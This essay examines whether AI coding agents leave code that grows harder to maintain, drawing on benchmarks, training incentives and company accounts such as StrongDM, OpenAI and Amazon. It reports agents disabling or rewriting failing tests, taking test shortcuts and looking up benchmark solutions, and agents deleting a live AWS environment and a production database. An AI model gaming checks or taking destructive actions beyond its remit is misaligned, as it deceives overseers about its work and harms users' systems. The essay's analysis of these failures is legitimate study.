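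*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. Its benchmark, originally called EvoClaw, divides the history of seven open-source projects in five programming languages into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development that may depend on earlier ones. An agent does the same milestones either separately, each starting from the developers' own code, or in sequence, on the code it has built up so far.

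Leading models scored above 80% on the developers' code, but the best configuration scored only 38% when working through the milestones in sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 21% on the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The scores combine the share of new tests the agent gets to pass with a penalty for the old tests it breaks, so they aren't pass rates, though people sometimes quote them that way. No agent completed more than 13% of the milestones in sequence without failing a test.

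The benchmark heavily penalizes breaking old behaviour. An average milestone has about 17 tests of new behaviour and 6,218 of old behaviour. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 100 old ones (1.6%) scores only 26% under the benchmark's formula. A drop from 80% to 38% therefore doesn't mean that half the software has stopped working.

The agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate while regressions accumulated. Deng and colleagues followed individual tests from the moment they broke and found that failures inherited from earlier milestones became increasingly common towards the end. Agents also worked harder late in the sequence, after an easier middle period when they could use what they had already learned about the project.

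The agents in this benchmark had detailed specifications, averaging 1,348 words, could run tests as they worked, and kept a summarised memory of earlier milestones. So better instructions and some memory weren't enough to prevent the decline. But no person chose the design or reviewed the code, both of which arefiva recommends doing.

The comparison still doesn't separate two reasons an agent may do badly when it works through the milestones in sequence. Its code may have become hard to change, or a bug from the third milestone may still be causing tests to fail at the tenth. Horthy's argument is mainly about code that is hard to change. A team might solve the other problem by fixing the bug.

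### The same task on different code

Two studies from 2026 try to separate bad structure from old bugs, and they reach different answers. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues started with 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks. They removed the bodies of the functions each task concerned and had an agent write new ones. They kept only versions that passed all the tests of existing behaviour. The same model then attempted the original task on its own version and on the human one.

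Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons. The biggest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7. Agents did better in three comparisons, but the largest gain, 6.2 points, came from a single task in a set of 16. When a model succeeded on only one version, it was the human-written one 64% of the time.

Bugs that the existing tests could detect can't explain this, because both versions passed those tests. Complexity can't explain it either, because it was about the same whether the human version or the agent's version led to success. The clearest fault in the code was in how functions handled bad input and errors. When an agent had changed that behaviour, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high.

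Suppose a human and an agent each write a function that looks up a customer's address. If there is no address, the human's version stops with an error, while the agent's returns an empty value. The existing tests don't cover missing addresses, so both versions pass. A later feature asks the customer for an address when it gets that error. With the agent's version there is no error, so the shop prints a blank label. An erosion score wouldn't reflect this difference, and a reviewer might miss it.

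This explains only a modest part of the gap. Patel and colleagues used a language model to trace the failures, and it linked about a fifth of them directly to changes in input or error handling. They checked 50 of the model's earlier labels by hand and repeated the main analysis with a second model. Those were sensible checks, given Sebastian's doubts about AI judges. The researchers asked the models to identify specific kinds of change, which is easier than rating quality.

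In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed agents through 100 sequences of three successive changes, drawn from 50 Python repositories. Each agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Five coding systems and two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and a version of DeepSeek V4, produced 1,996 of these pairs of attempts.

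All ten combinations solved fewer new tasks on their own code, by 5.6 percentage points on average. The gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both runs started from identical code, there was no such loss. The difference was much larger when a solution also had to pass every test from earlier changes:

| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success on developers' code | Success on agent's own code |
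|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Once the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, its disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues conclude that the main problem agents leave behind is broken behaviour, which later sessions almost never repair, and that agents' working code is as good a starting point as the developers'. They recommend that companies run all the old tests after every change rather than review agents' code for bad structure, which is nearly the opposite of Horthy's advice.

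In 28% of the cases with failing tests, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step, so the problem was an unfinished task rather than bad code. The agents also couldn't see the hidden tests, so a team that reruns its own tests after each change should inherit fewer failures.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies examined agent-written code that passed the existing tests, but only Patel and colleagues found that it hindered the next task. Their follow-up tasks always involved functions that the agent had just rewritten. In Pan and colleagues' study, 55 of the 200 later tasks had no functional connection to the earlier ones, which left less opportunity for a poor design to cause problems. The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, whereas Patel and colleagues found their largest drop in a benchmark built from professional codebases. The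 newer models in Pan and colleagues' study may also have written better code.

The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. On the new task alone, agents starting from their own working code scored 1.4 points lower, with a 95% interval from 4.0 points lower to 1.1 points higher. Patel and colleagues found an average drop of about 4 points for bug fixes, which is at the edge of that interval. Their drops of 6 to 8 points for new features and refactoring are harder to reconcile with it.

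In one case from Pan and colleagues, an agent working on a library for reading patches had to add a function that accepts plain text. It split the text in a way that lost the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. For the next task, the agent read its earlier code and copied the mistake into another part of the library. When it was given the developers' version of the earlier code instead, it solved that task. This is a small example of Horthy's mechanism, in which one bad decision becomes the pattern for later work, but a single good test would have caught the mistake at the start.

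The other case is a bigger problem for people who would rely on tests. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which had dropped some names the library used. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file. The agent changed only the places that the task exercised, and its version passed the tests for that task and the next one. But later code relied on the shared definitions, and at the third task the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests. The comparison is a little unfair, since people wrote the later code to fit the developers' solution. Even so, a reviewer who knew the project might have asked for the shared definitions at the start.

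Pan and colleagues also tested whether six structural features, including complexity and the number of other components a change affected, predicted when an agent's working code would hinder it. None did, but with only 36 such cases, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. When an agent solved a task from both starting points, it used about 3% more tokens on its own code, a difference that could be due to chance.

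That is hard to reconcile with HumanLayer's description of code that was miserable to work in, unless people and agents find different things difficult. An agent can read a thousand-line function in seconds, while an engineer might need an afternoon. Agents did the later work in all of these experiments. Patel and colleagues considered having people build on agents' code but decided that recruiting enough programmers was impractical. Horthy's worst case is an outage in which the agent has given up and a person has to take over. Erosion could matter a great deal in that situation and still barely predict an agent's next test results.

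## Why would models trained to pass tests write code that is hard to maintain?

Horthy's central argument in his June talk is that training rewards coding models for passing tests, so a messy solution that passes earns the same reward as a tidy one.

### How a test becomes a reward

A language model first learns to predict text, including a great deal of public code. AI companies then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software scores the results. For a coding agent, one round works roughly like this:

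1. The model gets a task, such as a bug report and a copy of the project, and attempts it many times. The attempts differ because the model's output is partly random.
2. Software scores each attempt.
3. The training process adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

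One common version subtracts the average score for a task from each attempt's score. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and three of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375. Training then reinforces each pass with a strength of 0.625 and discourages each failure with a strength of 0.375.

Horthy illustrated the scoring with a task from SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of real software issues in nine programming languages. Fastlane, an open-source Ruby tool for releasing mobile apps, crashed because its code didn't check for nil, Ruby's value for "nothing". A programmer had already fixed the bug, so a correct solution and tests for it existed.

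The evaluation software restores the project to its state before the fix and hides the solution and the new tests from the agent. When the agent finishes, the software saves the agent's work but undoes any edits to the test files, because models sometimes disable failing tests. It then adds the hidden tests and runs them along with the old ones. The agent gets the reward only if all the tests pass.

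These precautions make it hard to cheat, but they do nothing about design. Imagine that fastlane crashes when a user leaves an app's name blank. One agent handles blank names where the program reads its settings. Another adds a check at the line that crashed and overlooks a second command with the same bug. A third wraps the whole routine in an exception handler that catches and ignores all errors. If the hidden tests cover only a blank name in the first command, all three solutions pass and training reinforces them equally. But the third program will also continue without reporting an error when an upload fails.

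Horthy gave needless exception handlers and careless type casts as examples of what this training produces. A careless type cast makes the programming language treat a piece of data as a different kind of data, whether or not that is safe.

The all-or-nothing rule probably pushes models towards worse design habits than the ones they picked up from human code. If training ignored design, they might just keep those habits. Suppose an agent's quick fix has a 60% chance of passing, and reorganising the surrounding code first would carry a 5% risk of breaking an old test. Reorganising lowers the chance of success to 57% and brings no extra reward, so over many thousands of tasks, training would steer the model away from it.

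Copying a function and changing the copy is less likely to break existing tests than editing the original. Opus 4.5 copied its number-reading function this way in SlopCodeBench's circuit problem. A reward that penalizes every regression but ignores duplication would encourage this.

The weak point in Horthy's account is that he describes public benchmarks, while AI companies train on private tasks and mostly don't disclose the rewards. He acknowledged that benchmarks and training need separate data but said they are "shaped the same", which may well be true of much coding training. But his explanation doesn't fully apply to a company's models if it already deducts points for poor design during training.

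### Costs that appear months later

A company that wanted to penalise bad design would first have to detect it. Horthy called this "orders of magnitude harder" than checking that code runs, because the problems caused by bad architecture build up over months and years, long after the training attempt has ended.

Waiting wouldn't be enough, because the company would also have to trace the problem back to the decision that caused it. In the sales-tax example, the shop refunds the wrong amount only after the tax rate changes. By then the code may have gone through hundreds of other edits. The fault could lie with the agent that made the first copy of the calculation, the agent that made the fourth, or the person who updated three copies and missed the last. Researchers call this credit assignment.

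Simulating later maintenance during training could shorten the wait for feedback. On Mastra's podcast, Horthy complained that nothing in training punishes a model for leaving code that a smaller model, or a person six months later, can't work in. A company could build the smaller-model penalty by having one agent write a program and a weaker agent try to add the next few features. The first agent's reward would depend on how many of those features worked. SlopCodeBench already has problems in a suitable form, though it uses them for measurement, not training.

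The signal would be faint. Suppose the weaker agent succeeds 55% of the time on a tidy program and 50% on a messy one, which is close to the average gap Pan and colleagues found between developers' code and agents' code. Reliably telling the two programs apart would take about 1,600 attempts on each. Training can use fewer attempts per program because it averages rewards over many tasks, but each reward would still depend mostly on luck. The training might also mainly teach the model to leave fewer bugs, which seem to explain most of the gap that Pan and colleagues found.

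On longer tasks, an agent that makes a mess has to keep working in it, so some of the harm that would otherwise appear later shows up during the attempt. Horthy pointed to SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of 20 very long tasks from the company Abundant AI. He estimated that each takes around 400 hours and gave the example of cloning every feature of Microsoft Excel. An agent that wrote the same calculation four times early on could lose marks for it much later, even if it were scored only on tests. But a low score after 400 hours doesn't show which decision caused the trouble.

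He also named Datacurve's DeepSWE, which sets large tasks in open-source projects. Its tasks are new, so a model can't have learned the solutions from the projects' histories. That makes the scores more trustworthy, but they still don't measure how well the code is designed.

### What maintainers made of code that passed

If tests miss important faults, experienced programmers should reject much of the code that passes them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, checked this in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest.

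The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for issues from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench. Five models had written them, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 had passed the automated tests. They weren't told who or what had written each pull request. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason.

METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%. On this scale, scores from maintainers were about 24 percentage points lower than scores from tests. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests.

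Maintainers rejected some pull requests for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or disregard for the project's standards, and others because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Better tests could catch many of the faults in the second group without rewarding models for maintainability, so not all of the gap is evidence for Horthy's explanation.

The models also differed in ways that training to pass tests doesn't by itself explain. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. Anthropic's training didn't prevent that improvement, whatever the company changed between the two models.

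METR doesn't regard the gap as a fundamental limit on what models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. But METR also favoured the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The human fixes averaged only about 17 lines, too few to show much about how a codebase holds up over months.

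### Scoring code as a maintainer would

The next step is to turn a maintainer's judgment into a score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the criteria a solution must meet before they would merge it.

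| What the benchmark checks | How |
|---|---|
| The change works | Hidden tests |
| It breaks nothing and follows the project's formatting rules | The project's own build and checking commands |
| The agent's tests detect the problem | The tests must fail on the old code |
| The change stays within its task | Limits on which files, and how many lines, the agent may change |
| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | A language model compares it with a written criterion |

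The fastlane procedure undoes the agent's edits to test files, so it gives no credit for good tests. The check on the agent's tests fills that gap by running them on the code from before the fix. If a test for blank names already passes on that code, it is useless. Even the top models score under 45% on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which has 90 tasks on writing tests for real projects.

Some of FrontierCode's criteria are blockers, which means a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0. Any other solution's score depends on the weighted criteria it meets. If five attempts score 0, 0, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 48%, although three of the five (60%) are good enough to merge. A model's score therefore understates how often its work would be acceptable.

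In one task, the agent must write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` for a C++ project and use it for all the warnings the project prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if the maintainers later change `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. An ordinary test of the output would pass this code, but FrontierCode treats the problem as a blocker.

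Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on "thoroughness", which includes fixing the same bug wherever it occurs. The imagined fastlane agent that missed the second command would lose marks for that. Cognition published these scores for six of the models it ran on both versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
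|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third of eight models on the old version of the test to sixth on the new one, so the company has at least not designed a test that favors its product. Cognition may have tuned SWE-2 for work resembling the old tasks, or the model may perform poorly on larger ones. Kimi K3 lost about as many points as SWE-2.

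Newer models have raised the top score a little. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in Anthropic's launch figures, as reported in IT之家's *全球最强 AI 模型*. Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, which covers OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 soon afterwards, lists the same model at 45.6%, GPT-6.2 Astra at 44.2% and the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 43.8%. Because Fable's score differs by 3.5 points between the two reports, the ranking of these models is uncertain.

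These scores combine correctness, tests, scope and style, so they don't isolate maintainability. The criteria are also maintainers' predictions of what will cause trouble, and Lu and colleagues report no experiment testing whether code that meets them is easier to change later. Relying on experts' predictions, as human code review does, is a reasonable alternative to waiting for problems to appear, but its value depends on how good those predictions are.

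### A lasting limit or a missing reward?

FrontierCode suggests that rewarding models for better design is possible but expensive. At 40 hours each, 10,000 training tasks of the same standard would take 400,000 hours of expert work, or about 200 people working for a year. At an illustrative rate of $150 an hour, that would cost $60 million, which the largest AI developers could afford but a small company couldn't.

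AI developers have a commercial reason to train models to write maintainable code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "cleaner code style" but doesn't explain what training produced it. Cognition keeps the tasks in the FrontierCode benchmark private but offers to evaluate any developer's models. In a Hacker News discussion, the contributor swyx predicted that scores on the benchmark's main set of 100 tasks would pass 80% in less than a year. There is still no public evidence of a model trained specifically to make later changes easier, so it remains unproven that rewarding this would prevent decay over hundreds of changes.

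A high score might not show that a model writes maintainable code either. Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, says "we trust no eval" in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cognition. Cognition has its most discerning developers use each new model for real work and decide whether they would keep the code, but this trial lasts only a day.

### Can a model judge code it wouldn't write?

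FrontierCode uses a language model to apply expert criteria for readability and design. Horthy doubts that this can achieve much. "If the model knew what good code looks like, it would probably write it," he said in June.

This objection conflicts with his own explanation. If training rewards only passing tests, a model could recognise good design and still not produce it, because it was never rewarded for doing so. There is some evidence that lack of ability isn't the main obstacle for at least some models. In the plugin experiment by Chapados and colleagues, a general reminder accounted for most of Claude Haiku 5.5's improvement in structural erosion. A reminder of a few sentences can't teach a model software design, so Haiku must already have been able to write code that scored better.

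Judging can also be easier than writing because the judge has less to think about. An agent working on the `LOG_WARNING()` task has to find every warning, write the function, update the tests and foresee how the function might change. A judge with the maintainer's criterion only has to check whether each long warning goes through the new function. Reviewers can also notice things that capable authors missed. While auditing tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, one of Cognition's agents found a security hole in code that a project had adopted, and people at the company confirmed it before reporting it. This is a single case, and it concerns security rather than design, but it shows a model finding a fault in code it hadn't written.

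The judge's advantage depends heavily on the question. A specific criterion from someone who knows the project is much easier to apply than the 1-to-10 ratings that disappointed Sebastian, but then a person has already done the difficult part of the judging. A company can write down its general conventions once, but it can't easily list every design mistake an agent might make in a feature nobody has thought of yet.

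Lu and colleagues tried to make their criteria reliable. Each task's author looked for bad solutions that a lazy or dishonest programmer could get past the criteria, then wrote a valid solution of a different kind to check that the criteria accepted it. The task authors also wrote four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores separated them. The team reports 81% fewer grading errors than in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. That figure covers the whole grading system, including ordinary tests, so it doesn't measure the AI judge's accuracy alone.

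Using a judge as a reward is riskier than using it for a one-off evaluation, because training reinforces any trick that fools the judge. Agents already find shortcuts in benchmarks. Scale Labs changed its tasks after models such as Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 began looking up the projects' real solutions, and FrontierCode 1.1 gives zero to runs that use the internet unfairly, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. A judge that favours short functions could teach a model to split code into arbitrary pieces. Horthy is right to doubt that AI judges alone will solve the problem, but his reason is weak.

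### Does a training problem need a training solution?

Horthy cites the success of Claude Code as evidence that training matters more than the harness. Earlier tools such as Aider and Codebuff also let a model read, write, edit and search files and run commands. He said Claude Code pulled ahead because Anthropic had trained a model in the same harness it gave users. He added that OpenAI staff had made a similar point, that a company will always be at a disadvantage if it builds a harness but can't train the model.

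This is a good argument that training can do some things better than a harness can, but it doesn't rule out using a harness to make up for a fault in training. For example, a model that is bad at multiplying large numbers can use a calculator. And any automatic check good enough to reward well-designed code in training could also be used in a harness to reject bad code and have the agent try again.

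Suppose 30% of an agent's solutions are well designed. With a perfect check and five independent attempts, the harness would find a good solution 83% of the time. If the check instead accepted 90% of good solutions and 20% of bad ones, about 66% of the accepted solutions would be good. That is more than twice the original share, but about a third of the changes entering the codebase would still be badly designed. Horthy's concession that review agents can "raise the floor" fits this result better than his claim that no amount of harness engineering will help.

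Training has the clearer advantage when the model rarely produces a good design. If only 1% of its solutions are good, five attempts will include a good one about 5% of the time, however accurate the check is. Opus 4.8 split the long warnings consistently, so running it again probably wouldn't have helped much. Explaining what was wrong might have worked immediately, and a harness can do that too if somebody has written the rule.

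## What has happened at companies that let agents work unattended?

At least two teams have had agents write whole products for five months or more without requiring anyone to review the code, and both report that it works. Neither has published figures showing whether the code became harder to change. Horthy's evidence against the practice is mainly a rise in incidents across many companies and a series of outages at Amazon, but in most of those cases people were still writing or approving the changes.

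### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM sells software that controls access to companies' servers and databases. McCarthy, its co-founder and chief technology officer, set up a three-person AI team on 14 July 2025, with a rule against writing code by hand. HumanLayer stopped reading its code at about the same time, so the two companies probably used similar models, but they came to opposite conclusions. According to McCarthy, agents that kept extending a program used to accumulate errors until the product collapsed. He thinks this changed in October 2024, when Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 and agents' continued work began to make programs more correct.

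The team found that agents made little progress without tests and took shortcuts when they had them. A function that always returns "true" will pass a narrow test, and an agent that can edit a test can rewrite it to suit faulty code. So the team wrote scenarios, each describing a user's task from beginning to end, and often stored them outside the codebase, where the agents writing the code couldn't see them.

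In an invented example, a new employee asks for access to the company's project tracker and gets it once a manager approves. Simulated employees try this repeatedly, and a language model judges whether each attempt would have satisfied a real user. If 1,900 of 2,000 attempts pass, the score, which McCarthy calls "satisfaction", is 95%. Judging user satisfaction should be easier for a model than judging whether code is well designed.

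Real services limit how often a program can call them, so the team had agents build working imitations of six services, including Slack, the project tracker Jira and the login service Okta. Simon Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, describes the method in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026). As he understood it, an agent received a service's public documentation and wrote a program that responded in the same way as the service. The team aimed for full compatibility with the libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service. The team could then run thousands of scenarios an hour.

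This is a good answer to the problem that caused most of the damage in Pan and colleagues' experiment, which was broken behaviour that later sessions never repaired. An agent that breaks an old feature will soon fail a scenario that it can't edit. Scenarios don't measure how easy the code is to change, but if it became hard to change, either satisfaction should fall as the product grew or the agents should need more and more tokens to keep satisfaction up. McCarthy hasn't published satisfaction or token use over time.

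StrongDM's team open-sourced one of its programs, cxdb, which stores agents' conversation histories. It has about 32,000 lines of code, roughly as many as the codebase HumanLayer abandoned. McCarthy considers the factory a success, but he was describing his own team's work less than seven months after it began, and he didn't say how often the software had failed or how hard the failures were to fix.

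Willison was impressed but said the method would interest him far less if it cost $1,000 a day in tokens for each engineer, or about $20,000 a month. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that this way of working disrupts the usual ways of assigning responsibility for what software does, and that regulators aren't ready for it. Responsibility is a pressing question for StrongDM because its team was building security software.

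Delinea, another security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM soon afterwards, on 5 March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Two weeks later, Yubico and Delinea announced a joint product that requires a person to approve an agent's riskiest actions with a physical security key (Yubico, 2026). They advertised it for software factories with "human-gated deployment".

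This doesn't show a retreat from unattended development, because the person with the key approves a release and doesn't have to read any code. Delinea also sells the product to customers, and StrongDM's own team may work differently. The purchase isn't much of an endorsement of the factory either, because Delinea was buying an established access management business. It is unclear whether the team still ships unread code under its new owner.

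### OpenAI's million lines

OpenAI ran a larger experiment and reported more about what went wrong. In late August 2025, a team there started an internal product from an empty folder and banned hand-written code. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that five months later Codex had produced about a million lines, including documentation and internal tools as well as the product. Three engineers directed most of the work, and the team later grew to seven. They merged about 1,500 pull requests and estimated that the job took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers used the product.

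Horthy has forecast "a ball of spaghetti" after about 200 features. A pull request can be much smaller than a feature, so 1,500 pull requests may not amount to many more than 200 features. But that is still far more changes than any benchmark has tested, and the team was still adding to the code and merging changes faster than before.

People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and agents did almost all of the reviewing. The engineers decided what to build, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the results. When an agent got stuck, they asked what tool or information it lacked, then had Codex add it. The engineers enabled each agent to start its own copy of the product, operate it through a browser and read its logs. An agent could reproduce a bug, fix it and record a video of the result.

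The engineers also controlled the design closely. They divided each part of the product into fixed layers, from basic data types up to the screens that users see, and let code depend on other layers in only one direction. Automatic checks rejected code that broke these rules, and the error messages included instructions for the agent to fix the problem. Lopopolo says companies usually postpone such a strict design until they have hundreds of engineers, but his team needed it early on.

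Even so, the code deteriorated. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the codebase, including poor ones, and the product drifted from its intended design. Horthy blames the same mechanism for decay, and this account of it comes from a company with good reason to advertise its agents. At first, the three engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". That took three person-days a week, and they couldn't keep up as the volume of code grew.

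It then wrote its preferences down as rules. One requires agents to use shared helper functions instead of writing their own, which should prevent the repeated calculations in the sales-tax example. Background agents regularly search the code for violations, grade each area and propose small repairs. A person can approve most of the repairs in under a minute.

The experiment is probably the strongest evidence against Horthy's June claim about harnesses. OpenAI's team saw the decay he describes and responded with automatic checks and repair agents, without retraining the model. Lopopolo says the approach has worked well so far, but he gives no measurements of the code before and after.

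The case does less damage to Horthy's broader position, because people were still heavily involved. They designed the layers, spent their Fridays on repairs for months and used what they learned to write the rules. A company that merely stopped reading its agents' code would have none of that. Lopopolo also warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment, and that nobody yet knows whether a codebase written entirely by agents can stay coherent for years.

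His team also allowed changes into the product with few compulsory checks, reasoning that mistakes were easy to fix and waiting wasted a lot of time. That policy is reasonable for an internal trial version but would be much harder to defend for a system that handles payments.

### A glance before approving

At Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, a person still approves the agent's work, but the approval can mean very little. Sentry's *We have a Slopware Factory* describes Junior, an agent that employees instruct through Slack. Junior is credited with more commits than any other contributor at the company. This probably overstates its share of the work, since commits requested by many different employees presumably all carry its name.

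The post follows a single request. Its author asked Junior to remove an experimental task board from the agent's own code, without saying where the board's code was. Junior searched old conversations, found the feature and opened a pull request. The author glanced at the changes, thought something was probably wrong with them and approved them anyway, trusting the automated tests to catch any bugs. The request took five minutes of the author's time and cost $1.32.

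Deleting a failed experiment is one of the safest kinds of change, and it leaves less code to maintain, so a careful review might not have been worth the time. But the change is presumably recorded as reviewed at Sentry, although the author admits barely looking at it. Any study that compares reviewed with unreviewed code will have this problem.

The author says Junior's work is sometimes good and sometimes "utter garbage", and concludes that self-building, self-improving factories are a myth. The author thinks the state of the art for a company with real customers is an agent that saves people some tedious work. This supports Horthy's doubts about unattended development, but the post includes no figures on bugs or on how well Junior's code has lasted.

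A much bigger change succeeded at Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The old program already defined what the new one should do, so the agents could check their results against it. They didn't have to guess which features users would want next year, which is where most of the design decisions in a growing product come from. The port is good evidence that agents can produce a huge amount of working code under supervision, but it provides little evidence about how well that code can accommodate years of new requirements.

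### More incidents in Faros AI's data

The broadest evidence for Horthy's case is Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*, which he cited in June. It uses two years of records from 22,000 developers in about 4,000 teams. Their incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as they went from low to high use of AI.

For each team, Faros compared the two quarters in which it used AI least with the two in which it used AI most. Comparing teams with their own past is better than comparing enthusiastic companies with reluctant ones, which may differ in other ways. But a team's AI use mostly rose over time, and other things changed too. The team may have taken on a harder product, lost experienced staff or started recording incidents more carefully. These causes can't be separated from the effect of AI using this data.

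The size of the increase is also doubtful because it doesn't fit well with Faros' other figures:

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Lines changed per pull request | +51.3% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |

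If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%, assuming the number of developers stayed the same. But the two figures probably come from different sets of teams, since Faros included any measure for which it had data from at least six companies. Averaging percentages could also inflate the result. For example, if a small team goes from 1 incident to 6 and a large one goes from 40 to 34, the average change per team is an increase of 242.5%, even though total incidents fall from 41 to 40. Faros left out extreme values, which would reduce this effect but might not remove it.

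Larger pull requests explain some of the deterioration too. Bugs per pull request rose less than pull request size, so bugs per changed line may have fallen by about 15%. But incidents per changed line would still be more than twice as high as before. Faros says it plans to examine the effect of size in a future report.

The data also covers little unattended development. Agents working on their own initiative opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, so most of the code came from people using AI as a tool. The 31.3% rise in unreviewed merges is more relevant to Horthy's case, but Faros doesn't report whether those changes caused more incidents. The analysis dates from March 2026 and covers the previous two years, so most of the data must concern older models than the ones Horthy was discussing in June.

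Faros sells software for analysing engineering data, and several of its recommendations involve collecting and acting on more of that data. Its advice also differs from Horthy's. Faros considers tighter review the wrong response, because the bad code should never reach a reviewer. It wants companies to give agents better information, make automatic checks stricter, and reserve human review for the riskiest parts of the codebase.

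### The Amazon outages

Horthy also showed his June audience two headlines about Amazon that he took from an April talk by the programmer Mario Zechner. One, from the Financial Times, was about a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The other, from Business Insider, covered failures on Amazon's shopping site the following March.

According to the Financial Times report, as summarised in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, AWS engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to change a system that customers used. Kiro set out to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee telling the Financial Times of at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", after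 engineers let the AI work without intervening.

Amazon blamed the December outage on a person who had set up access permissions wrongly, and said the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool. It said the outage affected one tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and denied that the second outage happened.

Even if the Financial Times was right about everything, the incident doesn't show that agents degrade code. An agent with permission to delete a live system can do so on its first day, however well designed the codebase is. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar incident involving the engineer Alexey Grigorev. After a setup mistake on a new laptop, Claude Code deleted the live database behind his website, which held years of course data. The obvious remedy in both cases is to restrict what an agent can touch.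 The human check that Amazon added after its outage was a mandatory second review of access to live systems.

The March failures were far more serious. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four major incidents in one week, including one when shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. An internal document prepared for a meeting about the problem named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions, the document also listed other factors (Fortune, 2026).

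Business Insider then reported that Amazon had imposed a 90-day "code safety reset". The reset covered about 335 systems essential to shopping, such as ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. NDTV reported that engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

Amazon disputed much of this, saying that the incidents were unrelated, only one involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Business Insider could still be right about the double reviews if they applied to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

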